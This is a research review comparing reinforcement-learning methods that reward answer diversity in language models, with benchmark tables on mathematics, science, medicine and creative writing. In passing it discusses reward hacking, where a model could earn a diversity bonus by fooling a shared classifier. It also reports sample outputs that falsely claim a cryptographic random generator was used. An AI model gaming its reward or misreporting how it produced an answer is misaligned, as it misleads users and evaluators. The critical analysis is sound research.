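This is highest at $a = (2/n)^{1/(n-1)}$. For pairs, the best accuracy is 1, so the model should always answer correctly. For sets of four, it is 0.79, so a model that maximised the objective would fail about a fifth of the time even if it could always answer correctly. If the model could make every failure look like a different strategy, the best accuracy would drop to 0.67.

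In a related result, Hamid and colleagues prove that once the probability of a successful action is high enough, their objective starts to lower it. This protects against collapse, as they intend, when other successful actions exist. But the result doesn't require other successful actions, so it also applies when the model has found the only correct answer.

The incentive to fail disappears when the model knows enough working methods. Suppose it divides its probability equally among its working methods, never fails with them, and very rarely tries a hopeless new one. A set of four responses that includes the hopeless attempt then scores 0.125 more on average than other sets if the model has one working method, 0.047 more if it has two, and 0.019 less if it has three. In a group of eight, the attempt's advantage is half this difference, because half of the subsets in the mean contain it. The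 model is therefore rewarded for failure mainly on problems where it uses one or two methods. Some of these problems have other solutions to discover, but many may not. Only about a third of the problems in the MATH training set passed Lee and colleagues' test for having several workable strategies.

Poly-EPO doesn't reward failed exploration on problems the model never solves, because if every rollout is wrong, every set scores 0 and every advantage is 0. It rewards failed exploration most on problems the model already solves, although exploration seems more needed on the unsolved ones. Practice with a method on easier problems could still help with harder ones, since the same network handles both.

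These calculations describe the objective's optimum for a single problem, and training may stop long before a real model reaches it. The direct evidence is limited. Orney and colleagues tested two artificial tasks with unlimited valid solutions: multiplying numbers by splitting them up, and finding points on a polynomial's graph. They found more than five times as many distinct successful strategies as with GRPO, and the wrong answers also stayed more varied. These tasks favour the method because there is always another solution to find, and on the polynomial task, choosing a different $x$ was enough to count as a new strategy.

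### The case for diversity among correct answers only

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* that reinforcement learning narrows the distribution of correct responses but spreads probability more evenly among wrong ones, because it penalises the most probable errors hardest. Their method raises the reward for correct responses to which the model assigns low probability and lowers the reward for improbable wrong ones.

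Their experiments also show when undirected variety helps. An entropy bonus applied to all responses improved results on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, but hurt results on MATH500, a set of competition problems. An entropy penalty had the opposite effects. They attribute this to Countdown problems having many correct solutions and MATH500 problems having few. That fits the calculation above, in which accepting failed attempts is not worthwhile when there are few other solutions to find.

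Gai and colleagues prove that their reward is at least as good as an entropy bonus on both accuracy and diversity, but they assume that the training program already knows the correct reward of every possible response, which leaves nothing to explore. Their argument is therefore weaker against Poly-EPO than it first appears, because the reason to credit failed responses is that they may use methods whose value the model hasn't discovered yet.

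Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, add that wrong reasoning paths vastly outnumber right ones, so encouraging variety in general will mostly produce new errors. Their method, VEPO, adds an entropy term that counts only correct responses. It achieved higher average accuracy than GRPO over six mathematics benchmarks, for both model sizes they tried. It also produced more distinct strategies when they compared equal numbers of correct solutions to the same MATH500 problems. So a model can become more varied without any credit for incorrect responses, although they did not compare VEPO with a set-based method. Their point about wrong paths outnumbering right ones also applies less directly to Poly-EPO, which rewards a new cluster rather than every new sequence of words.

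### Crediting failures that prove useful

*SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the originators of set reinforcement learning, tries a stricter test of whether a wrong answer deserves credit. The model first writes several independent solutions. The program groups them into sets, and the model reads each set and writes new, final solutions. Only these final solutions get a reward. As in Poly-EPO, each original solution receives the average advantage of the sets that contained it, but a set's score is now the success rate of the final solutions written after reading it.

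A wrong solution therefore gets credit if it helps the model reach the right answer, for example by supplying a useful intermediate result. A solution gets no credit just for being unusual, and the method needs neither a judge nor a diversity score. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and compared SPIRAL with GRPO at the same token budget per problem. They report that with more attempts, SPIRAL's pass@k improved up to 11 times as efficiently as GRPO's. They did not count strategies or compare SPIRAL with Poly-EPO, so it isn't clear whether this form of credit also produces more varied methods.

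## Results on mathematics, physics and medicine

On competition mathematics, DARLING, Uniqueness-Aware RL and Poly-EPO all solved more problems than GRPO when the model had many attempts at each one. Uniqueness-Aware RL also did somewhat better in physics and marginally better in medicine. It is less clear whether the models gained new strategies, because most of the results are pass@k scores, which don't measure how many strategies a model uses.

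### DARLING on competition mathematics

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base on 10,000 problems from DeepScaleR, with eight rollouts per group and a program to check the answers. They tested the models on three 2025 contests with 30 problems each (AIME, HMMT and Brumo) and on the 675 problems of OlympiadBench. To estimate pass@k, they sampled 256 solutions per problem. The table gives the percentages for GRPO first and DARLING second.

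| Test | 4B, pass@1 | 4B, pass@128 | 14B, pass@1 | 14B, pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 19.5 → 20.1 | 53.3 → 62.3 | 25.9 → 26.5 | 60.6 → 71.3 |
| HMMT 2025 | 7.1 → 10.3 | 26.7 → 39.2 | 10.9 → 17.2 | 34.4 → 50.4 |
| Brumo 2025 | 24.7 → 31.7 | 63.2 → 68.3 | 40.4 → 43.3 | 73.5 → 82.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 42.3 → 45.5 | 70.4 → 74.4 | 51.8 → 57.6 | 71.6 → 76.4 |
| Average of the four | 23.4 → 26.9 | 53.4 → 61.0 | 32.2 → 36.1 | 60.0 → 70.2 |

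Li and colleagues report average gains of 3.51 points for pass@1 and 7.62 for pass@128 with the 4B model, and 1.90 and 10.16 with the 14B model. The 1.90 is probably a misprint, because their full results give a gain of 3.9 points.

At pass@128, both models gained most on HMMT, the hardest of the four tests. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that exploration matters more on harder problems. But HMMT has only 30 problems, so the gains of 12.5 and 16.0 points amount to about four and five extra problems. The average gives each test the same weight, so the 90 contest problems together count three times as much as the 675 in OlympiadBench. If every problem counted equally, the gains at pass@128 would be 4.6 points for the 4B model and 5.7 for the 14B model.

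OlympiadBench therefore provides the best evidence, and DARLING leads there in all four columns. Li and colleagues say they chose tests released at about the same time as Qwen3 so that the model couldn't have seen the problems, but OlympiadBench is older, dating from 2024. Earlier exposure would inflate the scores for both methods, so it matters less for the comparison between them.

Li and colleagues don't report how much the mathematics results vary between training runs. A rough estimate comes from Lee and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO three times and found a standard deviation of 0.8 points in pass@1 on OlympiadBench. DARLING's leads on the same benchmark were 3.3 and 5.8 points, so random variation between runs probably doesn't explain them.

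DARLING also differs from GRPO in not dividing by the standard deviation. When Li and colleagues tested that change alone on the 4B model, pass@1 rose only from 23.4% to 23.5%. The gain seems to depend on the classifier, since a reward for unusual word sequences left pass@1 slightly below GRPO's.

On HMMT, both sizes of model trained with DARLING solved about as many problems in 16 attempts as the GRPO models did in 128. On AIME, the two 14B models had equal scores at eight attempts, and the DARLING model scored higher with more attempts. One would expect this if the DARLING models' attempts differed more from one another. But Li and colleagues didn't count strategies in the mathematics experiments, so the extra successes could also come from using the same strategies more reliably on hard problems.

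### Uniqueness-Aware RL in three subjects

Hu and colleagues tested their method on Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B, all of which had already learned to follow instructions. Besides the MATH problems, they used 7,000 textbook questions for training in physics and 3,000 clinical cases for training in medicine. They summarise each pass@k curve by the area under it:

$$\text{AUC@}K = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{\text{pass@}k + \text{pass@}(k+1)}{2}$$

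This is close to the average of pass@k over every $k$ from 1 to $K$. At $K = 64$, half of that range lies above 32 attempts, so the number depends mostly on performance with many attempts and very little on pass@1.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the results were:

| Test | Problems | K = 64: original | GRPO | Uniqueness-Aware | K = 256: original | GRPO | Uniqueness-Aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 60 | 0.131 | 0.116 | 0.160 | 0.302 | 0.273 | 0.335 |
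| Humanity's Last Exam, mathematics | 856 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.138 | 0.291 | 0.273 | 0.291 |
| OlympiadBench, physics | 236 | 0.212 | 0.228 | 0.236 | 0.322 | 0.304 | 0.347 |
| MedCaseReasoning, medicine | 897 | 0.555 | 0.560 | 0.564 | 0.682 | 0.686 | 0.690 |

Uniqueness-Aware RL beat GRPO in every comparison. On AIME at $K = 64$, it scored 0.160, compared with 0.116 for GRPO and 0.131 for the original model. About a third of the gain over GRPO therefore comes from avoiding GRPO's drop below the original model, and the rest is an improvement on the original model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts, the method only matched the original model at $K = 256$.

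Hu and colleagues write that the gains shrink as $K$ grows to 256, but their figures show this only for Humanity's Last Exam. The lead over GRPO grew from 0.044 to 0.062 on AIME and from 0.008 to 0.043 in physics. These increases fit their argument better than shrinking gains would.

In medicine, the lead was 0.004 at every $K$, or about four cases out of 897. One possible reason is that a diagnosis allows fewer strategies than a mathematics problem. Another is that the medical prompt gives the judge little guidance on what counts as a strategy. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and the lead is small enough to be due to chance.

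Hu and colleagues also compared the method with two other ways of preserving exploration, but only on Qwen3-8B and in two domains. DAPO changes GRPO's clipping and sampling rules so that the model's token choices stay more random. Forking Token concentrates the updates on the small share of tokens where the model's next-token probabilities were most spread out.

| Qwen3-8B | Humanity's Last Exam, K = 64 | K = 128 | Physics, K = 64 | K = 128 |
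|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.200 | 0.251 | 0.352 | 0.371 |
| GRPO | 0.190 | 0.242 | 0.345 | 0.359 |
| DAPO | 0.201 | 0.258 | 0.361 | 0.375 |
| Forking Token | 0.205 | 0.261 | 0.354 | 0.368 |
| Uniqueness-Aware RL | 0.217 | 0.264 | 0.365 | 0.381 |

Uniqueness-Aware RL came first in each column, but its lead over DAPO was much smaller than its lead over GRPO. In physics at $K = 64$, it led DAPO by 0.004, or about one problem out of 236. DAPO is a much simpler change to GRPO and needs no judge, yet it achieved a good part of the improvement.

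The gains on OLMo-3-7B were also modest. At $K = 64$, the score rose from 0.155 with GRPO to 0.159 on Humanity's Last Exam, and from 0.263 to 0.277 in physics. Hu and colleagues left out AIME and medicine for OLMo and Qwen3-8B because the original models were already right roughly 75% to 87% of the time, so the large AIME gain was measured on only one model.

Lucky guesses can also raise AIME scores when a model has many attempts, because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would have a 12% chance of finding the answer within 128 attempts and a 23% chance within 256. A model that makes more varied mistakes would therefore score higher at large $k$ even if it understood nothing more. This probably explains only part of the gains, because DARLING's largest gains at pass@128 were on HMMT, where answers are often expressions or larger numbers and so are harder to guess.

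### The check against human solutions

To test whether their model had learned more strategies, Hu and colleagues compared its solutions with ones written by people. They chose 20 hard AIME problems and collected human solutions to each, typically three to five. They merged solutions that followed the same plan to get a list of human strategies for each problem. They then sampled 32 solutions from Qwen2.5 before and after training, discarded the wrong ones, and matched the rest to the list. The score, *cover@32*, is the share of human strategies that a model used at least once.

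The two models tied on 16 problems, and the trained model did better on the other four. On one geometry problem, the original model found two of five human strategies and the trained model found all five. On a counting problem, the original model found one of four and the trained model found three.

This is better evidence of variety than pass@k, since people defined the strategies and the training judge wasn't used for scoring. But the comparison is with the original model, so it doesn't show what the uniqueness weight adds to GRPO. Ordinary GRPO might also have raised the score by producing more correct solutions, because cover@32 fixes only the number of attempts. For example, if a problem has five strategies and a model uses each equally often, four correct solutions would include about 3.0 strategies on average, and 16 would include about 4.9. Lee and colleagues' strategy coverage avoids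 this problem by comparing equal numbers of correct solutions.

The sample is also small. If neither model were better, the trained model would still win all four untied problems one time in 16. And a tie can mean that neither model solved the problem, in which case we learn nothing about their strategies.

### Poly-EPO against an added bonus

Orney and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for two passes over Polaris-53k, a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They compared Poly-EPO with GRPO and with GRPO+DIV, which adds a rarity bonus to each response's reward. The comparison between Poly-EPO and GRPO+DIV is the best controlled in the three papers, because the two methods use the same judge and clustering method and differ only in how they turn clusters into rewards.

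Orney and colleagues tested the models on AIME 2025 and 2026, BeyondAIME, two HMMT contests from 2025, and Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics questions. Poly-EPO's pass@k rose faster with $k$ than either alternative's, and they reported gains of up to 20%. The original model overtook both alternatives from as few as 32 attempts, so this version of the rarity bonus did not preserve the original model's range.

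Under Poly-EPO, the number of distinct strategies among correct rollouts rose during training. But the judge used in training counted these strategies, so the number would also rise if the model learned to write solutions that only this judge classified as different.

Two further analyses don't depend on the judge. The first measured *branching*, the point at which sampled solutions to one problem stop sharing opening tokens. Solutions from the Poly-EPO model branched much earlier than those from the GRPO model. Orney and colleagues interpret this as early commitment to different strategies. But two solutions also branch if one opens with "First" and the other with "We", so earlier branching could reflect wording alone.

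The second used *majority voting*, in which the model answers a problem several times and the most common answer is chosen. Poly-EPO's accuracy matched or exceeded the alternatives' as the number of votes grew, even though its chosen answers received a smaller share of the votes. The accuracy is encouraging, since voting can fail when a model's answers scatter. The lower vote share is harder to read as a sign of more strategies, because each problem has one correct answer and all working strategies lead to it. A model whose answers vary more is therefore mostly making more varied mistakes.

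The two artificial tasks with unlimited solutions, which used the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base, give clearer evidence of variety. GRPO quickly settled on a single successful strategy in both, while Poly-EPO found more than five times as many. In the multiplication task, Gemini-2.0-Flash judged the strategies, such as writing $343 \times 67$ as $(340 + 3)(70 - 3)$. The polynomial task needed no judge because answers counted as different whenever their coordinates differed. Judging errors therefore can't explain the polynomial result, although finding another $x$ is far easier than finding another proof.

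### Whether more strategies lead to more correct answers

Training changes a model's accuracy and its strategies at the same time, so none of these experiments isolates the value of variety. To isolate it, Lee and colleagues took the 469 problems in their evaluation set that passed the test for several workable strategies, and gave a solver model the written plans for each problem. The model wrote several solutions for every plan. The researchers then assembled sets of 4, 8 or 16 solutions that followed one, two or four plans, with equal numbers from each plan. The average quality of a single solution was the same in every kind of set, so only the mix of strategies differed.

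They scored each set by majority vote, by the answer that a separate scoring model rated highest (*best-of-N*), and by whether any solution was correct (pass@k). The table shows percentage accuracy for sets of 16 solutions that covered one, two or four strategies.

| Solver | Majority vote | Best-of-16 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.1, 62.9, 64.9 | 67.0, 70.9, 72.7 | 81.7, 84.6, 86.2 |
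| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.0, 51.4, 57.4 | 46.5, 51.4, 54.9 | 69.3, 74.1, 77.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2, 69.6, 71.6 | 72.6, 76.3, 78.8 | 83.9, 87.3, 89.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with its own plans | 67.4, 68.6, 69.8 | 74.6, 75.6, 75.8 | 84.6, 86.1, 86.7 |

Accuracy rose with the number of strategies in every row. In some cases, using more strategies improved accuracy more than doubling the number of solutions did. With Qwen2.5-3B, a majority vote over four solutions from four strategies was right 56.6% of the time, compared with 55.6% for eight solutions from one strategy.

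For pass@k, simple mathematics guarantees an improvement on average. Suppose that $u$ plans succeed with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_u$. If all $m$ solutions follow one plan chosen at random, the chance that they all fail is the average of $(1-p_i)^m$. If each plan gets $m/u$ solutions, the chance is the geometric mean of the same quantities, which can't be larger:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{u} (1-p_i)^{m/u} \;\leq\; \frac{1}{u}\sum_{i=1}^{u} (1-p_i)^m$$

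If one plan works half the time and another never works, four solutions from a randomly chosen plan include a correct one 47% of the time, while two solutions from each plan do so 75% of the time. Mixing plans protects against spending every attempt on a bad one. It was therefore bound to improve pass@k, and the pass@k column shows by how much.

Majority voting has no such guarantee, because adding a bad plan can add votes for a wrong answer. Gains there are therefore more informative, and suggest that wrong answers reached by different strategies match less often than those reached by the same strategy.

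The benefit was smaller when the model wrote the strategies itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote them for the first three rows. When GPT-4o-mini wrote its own, the gain from using four strategies instead of one fell from 5.3–6.4 points to 1.2–2.4 points, and the best-of-16 gain was no longer statistically significant. This version is closer to ordinary use, where no stronger model supplies the strategies. GPT-4o-mini's strategies may have been less distinct, or it may have tended to write ones it could already carry out, which would also explain its higher accuracy with a single strategy.

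Lee and colleagues then asked whether a model benefits from looking for alternatives that it can't carry out. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on responses that each contained three correct solutions to a problem. One version learned from responses with three different strategies, and the other from responses that presented a single strategy in three formats. When asked for one solution, the two versions were about equally accurate (69.0% and 68.3%).

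When asked for three solutions, the model trained on different strategies did better overall, but the gain depended on the problem. On problems where Qwen3-4B could carry out the alternative strategies, the model trained on different strategies led by 11.7 points (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 16.1). On 30 problems whose alternatives worked for a stronger model but not for Qwen3-4B, it led by 3.5 points (−0.4 to 7.5). The intervals overlap slightly and the second group is small, so the difference between the groups is likely but not certain.

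The size of the first gain also deserves some caution. On OlympiadBench, the format-trained model got 55.5% of its individual solutions right but had at least one correct solution for 65.8% of problems. Its three solutions to each problem were meant to use the same strategy, so this gap suggests that rewriting a solution often introduced errors. The model trained on different strategies had at least one correct solution for 69.8% of problems, only 4 points more. On AIME, it was slightly behind by this measure, at 56.7% against 58.3%.

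These tests suggest that variety helps a model that can already use several strategies with some success. They don't show that variety caused the gains from DARLING, Uniqueness-Aware RL or Poly-EPO, and Lee and colleagues' training experiments give a reason to doubt it. They tested a version of DIVER, a method that rewards correct solutions for being worded differently from others in the group. Over three training runs on Qwen2.5-3B, it averaged 66.5% on pass@32 and 1.61 on strategy coverage, compared with 65.1% and 1.71 for GRPO. The difference in coverage is within the variation between runs, so the method seems to have improved pass@32 without adding strategies. Similarly, a reward from a language-model judge raised pass@1, but a held-out judge counted fewer strategies.

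### How the methods compare with one another

The original papers don't show which of the three methods works best. In mathematics, Li and colleagues compared DARLING only with GRPO and variants of their own reward. They had a baseline that favours improbable responses, but tested it only on open-ended requests. Hu and colleagues cite DARLING without testing it, and Orney and colleagues cite both earlier methods without testing either. GRPO+DIV uses the same measure of rarity as Uniqueness-Aware RL, but adds it to the reward, so it also rewards wrong answers. Its weak results therefore aren't evidence against Hu and colleagues' formula.

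The published gains can't be reliably compared either, even where the papers' setups seem to overlap. Li and colleagues and Orney and colleagues both trained Qwen3-4B-Base with eight rollouts per group and tested it on AIME 2025 and HMMT, but their GRPO baselines behaved differently. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the GRPO model was still ahead of the original model at 128 attempts, 53.4% to 50.2% on average. In Orney and colleagues' experiment, the original model began to overtake the GRPO model at about 32 attempts. The training problems and the length of training differed, and a method looks better when its baseline has collapsed further.

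Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) later compared a different selection of diversity methods under one set-up in *Breaking Winner-Takes-All*. They introduced GCPO, which divides a group's total reward among its correct rollouts according to how much each adds to the spread of their embeddings. They tested it on two Qwen3 base models against GRPO, DAPO, DIVER, Div-R1 and DQO, which rewards a group for having widely spread embeddings. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

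| Model | GRPO | DAPO | Div-R1 | DIVER | DQO | GCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.4% | 29.6% | 29.7% | 31.8% | 32.9% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.3% | 38.9% | 41.3% | 42.8% | 44.4% | 46.9% |

GCPO needs no equivalence judge, and it added only 3.7 seconds to a training step of 317 seconds. Chen and colleagues describe the AIME scores as averages over 16 attempts, but every AIME score for GRPO, DAPO and the original models is a multiple of 1/30, which is what a single attempt at each of 30 problems would give. These baselines may therefore be much noisier than the other scores, which weakens the comparison with GCPO.

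The ranking also differs from the one in Lee and colleagues' experiments. On Qwen3-4B, DQO beat GRPO by 5 points. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, DQO's pass@1 on OlympiadBench was 31.9%, against 37.1% for GRPO. The models, training data and tests all differed, so each result could be right for its own setting. A method's lead in one paper is therefore weak evidence that it would lead elsewhere.

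*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (October 2026) describes three baselines that encourage diversity among newly sampled responses. One is DQO, another favours unlikely responses, and the third rehearses the original model's solutions. The baselines do not include DARLING, Uniqueness-Aware RL or Poly-EPO.

Studies also haven't compared methods that use a judge with methods that spread probability over correct answers without one. Lochab and colleagues' method, which is of the second kind, improved pass@k at larger $k$ on three models and stayed competitive with GRPO at pass@1. The share of equations unique to one correct solution was 45% higher than with GRPO on AIME and 13% higher on MATH. Unique equations are a poor guide to differences in strategy, but most of the evidence for judge-based methods is also pass@k. To justify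 the extra computation a judge requires, an experiment would have to show that it adds strategies or correct answers beyond what methods without a judge achieve.

The effect of model size is also uncertain. Li and colleagues trained the largest model in any of these experiments, with 14 billion parameters. DARLING's average gains were slightly larger on it than on the 4-billion-parameter model, which is a good sign, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

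## Results on creative writing and open-ended requests

For a story or a shopping recommendation, unlike a mathematics problem, both the quality and diversity parts of the reward come from learned models. Most of the evidence on such requests comes from DARLING, which produced more distinct answers than training for quality alone. Language-model judges also preferred its responses, but a good part of that preference came from a change to GRPO unrelated to diversity.

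### DARLING against training for quality alone

Li and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 10,000 random prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The reward model Athene-RM-8B scored quality, and the ModernBERT classifier compared the responses in each group of eight. Besides GRPO, they tested two other methods, both meant to preserve variety. DivPO trains on pairs of responses, preferring the most diverse of the good ones to the least diverse one. GRPO-Unlikeliness raises the reward for responses to which the model assigned a low probability.

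GPT-4o judged responses in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. In EQ-Bench's creative-writing test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared pieces written for 32 prompts, and these comparisons determined an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players.

The experiments measured variety by NoveltyBench's count of distinct answers, usually among ten responses to each prompt. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) lists the benchmark's four kinds of prompt: random choices such as a die roll, factual questions with many valid answers such as naming an African capital, creative writing, and requests for opinions or recommendations.

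| Model and training | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard 2.0, creative writing | EQ-Bench | NoveltyBench, distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 31.9% | 7.1% | 636 | 5.28 |
| 8B, GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 659 | 2.08 |
| 8B, DivPO | 43.5% | 54.4% | 639 | 4.34 |
| 8B, GRPO-Unlikeliness | 45.6% | 59.5% | 724 | 3.53 |
| 8B, DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 905 | 5.49 |
| 70B, before training | 44.6% | 17.7% | 737 | 2.95 |
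| 70B, GRPO | 73.3% | 89.7% | 1261 | 2.31 |
| 70B, GRPO-Unlikeliness | 69.5% | 84.2% | 1346 | 3.15 |
| 70B, DARLING | 80.4% | 91.2% | 1531 | 4.26 |

GRPO cut the 8B model's number of distinct answers by more than half, while DARLING did not reduce it. The 70B model started with much less variety, and DARLING raised its number of distinct answers by 44%. The other two methods also kept more variety than GRPO but scored lower than GRPO on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard's creative prompts, whereas DARLING scored higher than GRPO on both.

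The gain in quality is the more surprising result, because the diversity score doesn't measure how good a response is. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to exploration, meaning that a model finds better responses by trying more kinds during training. The lead over GRPO was clearest on EQ-Bench, at 246 points for the 8B model and 270 for the 70B model. On an ordinary Elo scale, a lead of that size means winning about 80% of comparisons, but this conversion is rough because Li and colleagues report normalised ratings.

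EQ-Bench also scores individual qualities of the writing. Compared with models of similar overall rating, the 8B DARLING model did best on being interesting and original and on avoiding clichés. This could be because clichés tend to appear in most of a group's responses, so a reward for differing from the group would discourage them.

DARLING kept its advantage over GRPO when Li and colleagues varied the sampling temperature from 0.2 to 1.2, offering better combinations of variety and quality at both model sizes. However, the quality scores in this test came from NoveltyBench's reward model, which Li and colleagues call vulnerable to reward hacking.

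### What dropping the standard deviation contributed

DARLING multiplies the reward by a diversity score and drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Li and colleagues tested the two changes separately on the 8B model. They also tried a third reward, which replaces the classifier with a count of unusual 4-grams (sequences of four words or tokens).

| Reward | Divides by standard deviation | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard 2.0, creative writing | Distinct answers |
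|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | Yes | 48.74% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| Quality only | No | 52.57% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Quality × classifier | Yes | 51.64% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
| Quality × classifier (DARLING) | No | 55.15% | 68.8% | 5.49 |
| Quality × 4-grams | Yes | 48.48% | 65.3% | 2.79 |
| Quality × 4-grams | No | 53.82% | 71.9% | 3.59 |

DARLING leads ordinary GRPO by 6.4 points on AlpacaEval and by 7.7 on Arena-Hard's creative prompts, but removing the division from GRPO accounts for 3.8 and 7.0 of those points, respectively. GRPO without the division is therefore the fairer baseline. DARLING beats it by 2.6 points on AlpacaEval, a borderline gap, and by 0.7 on Arena-Hard's creative prompts, well within that benchmark's margin of about three points.

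The effect on variety is much clearer. Removing the division from GRPO raised the number of distinct answers only from 2.08 to 2.28, so almost all of the increase to 5.49 depends on the classifier. The comparison did not include the 70B model or EQ-Bench, so it is unclear how much of the large EQ-Bench gain comes from diversity.

The division does harm because a reward model's scores are noisy. Li and colleagues write each score as $r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $f_i$ is the true merit of the response and $\varepsilon_i$ is an error with variance $\tau^2$. The standard deviation $\sigma_r$ that GRPO divides by then includes the noise:

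$$\sigma_r^2 \approx \operatorname{Var}(f) + \tau^2$$

The division gives the advantages for every prompt the same spread, even when the responses barely differ in quality. Suppose four responses to one prompt score 3 and four score 7. Eight responses to a second prompt are equally good, but noise in the scoring gives half of them 5.0 and half 5.1. With the division, the advantages are −1 and +1 for both prompts, so the model learns as much from the noise as from the real difference. Without it, they are ±2 for the first prompt and ±0.05 for the second. Checking a mathematics answer introduces no such noise, which explains why the same change made almost no difference in mathematics.

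Noise alone doesn't obviously explain why the division reduced DARLING's variety so much (3.35 distinct answers against 5.49). Another likely reason is that the division gives repetitive groups less influence relative to varied ones. Suppose every response in a group has a quality score of 5 and seven of the eight say the same thing. If the diversity score is the share of other responses that differ, the odd one out has a reward of 5 and the rest have 0.71. A second group might have eight different answers with quality scores of 5.0 or 5.1. Without the division, the odd one out in the first group has an advantage of 3.75, which is 75 times that of the better responses in the second group. With the division, its advantage is only 2.6 times as large as theirs.

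The 4-gram reward credits a response for the share of its 4-grams that appear in no other response in the group. Without the division, it matched DARLING on judged quality, scoring slightly lower on AlpacaEval and slightly higher on Arena-Hard. A trained judge may therefore be unnecessary if only the quality of single responses matters. The judge does increase the number of distinct answers, which reached only 3.59 with the 4-gram reward.

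The share of distinct word sequences was also a poor measure of variety on these tasks. When GRPO reduced the 70B model's number of distinct answers from 2.95 to 2.31, its share of distinct 4-grams rose from 91.7% to 94.6%.

### A reward and a test with the same labels

The count of distinct answers is not fully independent of DARLING's reward, because the NoveltyBench classifier that produces the count and the classifier in the reward were each trained on 1,000 of the same 1,100 human labels.

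The reward classifier probably also learned from responses to the test prompts, because Li and colleagues report that the labels cover 1,100 prompts and that the benchmark has the same number. The language model trained on a separate sample of prompts.

Sharing labels could inflate the measured variety because both classifiers make mistakes. Each disagreed with the human label on more than a fifth of held-out pairs. If both learned the same shortcut, such as treating any added detail as new content, the model could earn its bonus by adding details, and the test would count the result as variety.

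The 4-gram reward used no human labels, yet it raised the number of distinct answers from 2.28 to 3.59 when neither method divided by the standard deviation, so fitting the labels can't explain that part of the gain. Fitting the labels could explain some of the further rise to 5.49, and new human labels for DARLING's own responses would show how much.

Another problem is that the test classifier can read only 512 tokens, while Li and colleagues let the models write up to 4,096 on NoveltyBench. Its output for a long story presumably depends on the opening. This matters less for the many prompts that ask for a single item, and *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* describes the benchmark's prompts as intentionally simple, often with short outputs. But such simple prompts also make NoveltyBench a limited test of variety in creative writing.

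### The same answer with a new reason

Sample responses suggest what the classifiers might be counting. Asked to pick a number between 1 and 100, the original 70B model chose 53 all four times. After DARLING training, it chose 53, 73, 67 and 53. Asked for a random animal, it went from four quokkas to an axolotl, two quokkas and a narwhal. In the wallet example, the trained model suggested Bellroy in two of four answers. In all three examples, the number of distinct answers rose from one to three.

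The repeated answers came with different explanations. One quokka response praised the animal's unusual traits, and the other described where quokkas live and what threatens them. By NoveltyBench's standard, such variation counts only if it benefits the user. The second quokka response might well benefit someone curious about animals, but getting 53 again doesn't help someone who wanted a random number.

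DARLING's classifier cannot make this distinction because it compares the responses without reading the request. It could therefore give both 53s full credit if their explanations differ enough, in which case the reward would do less to make the model spread its choices evenly. Four uniform random draws from 100 numbers would contain a repeat only about 6% of the time, and the repeated number in this example was the one the model had previously favoured.

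Some of the explanations are also false. Three of the four number responses claim that the choice came from a cryptographically strong random number generator. The training setup gave the model no such tool, and the model wrote the number as text. The wallet responses also add long justifications that the user did not want.

It is unclear whether the diversity reward caused these additions. The examples compare DARLING with the original model rather than the GRPO model, so the quality reward alone might have produced the additions. AlpacaEval gives some indirect support for this, since training for quality alone also seems to have made answers longer. For the 8B models, correcting for length lowered the GRPO model's win rate by 8 points and DARLING's by 10, but the original model's by less than one. The diversity reward may then have encouraged the model to vary the extra text.

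### DARLING as a baseline in later work

Two later papers retrained DARLING on Qwen3-8B and found that it increased variety much less than their own methods did. Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, argue that any method of this kind faces a paradox, since reinforcing a creative response makes it more likely to recur and therefore less novel. Their method leaves the answering model unchanged and trains a second model to write a short hint, called a primer, that steers the first towards an unusual response. They also tested DGRPO, which multiplies a response's quality by its embedding distance from the rest of the group.

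The paradox applies less directly to DARLING because its bonus shrinks as a response becomes common within its groups. The reward therefore pushes the model towards a balance between answers rather than repeating one success. But it does not push the model away from what it would have written before training. Albalak and colleagues call moving away in this sense *deviation*, and they trained models with DARLING and DGRPO both with and without an added reward for it.

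Each method produced 64 responses to each of 100 NoveltyBench prompts, and a large Qwen model scored their quality out of 100. The last column of the table shows the number of distinct answers among only those responses that scored above the original model's average and were far enough in embedding distance from all 64 of the original model's responses.

| Method | Quality | Distinct answers | Distinct answers, filtered |
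|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 90.5 | 18.1 | – |
| DARLING | 93.6 | 20.5 | 1.8 |
| DGRPO | 87.5 | 37.1 | 6.0 |
| Creative priming | 88.2 | 39.5 | 16.1 |
| DARLING, with deviation reward | 88.4 | 28.1 | 16.4 |
| DGRPO, with deviation reward | 77.3 | 33.4 | 7.6 |
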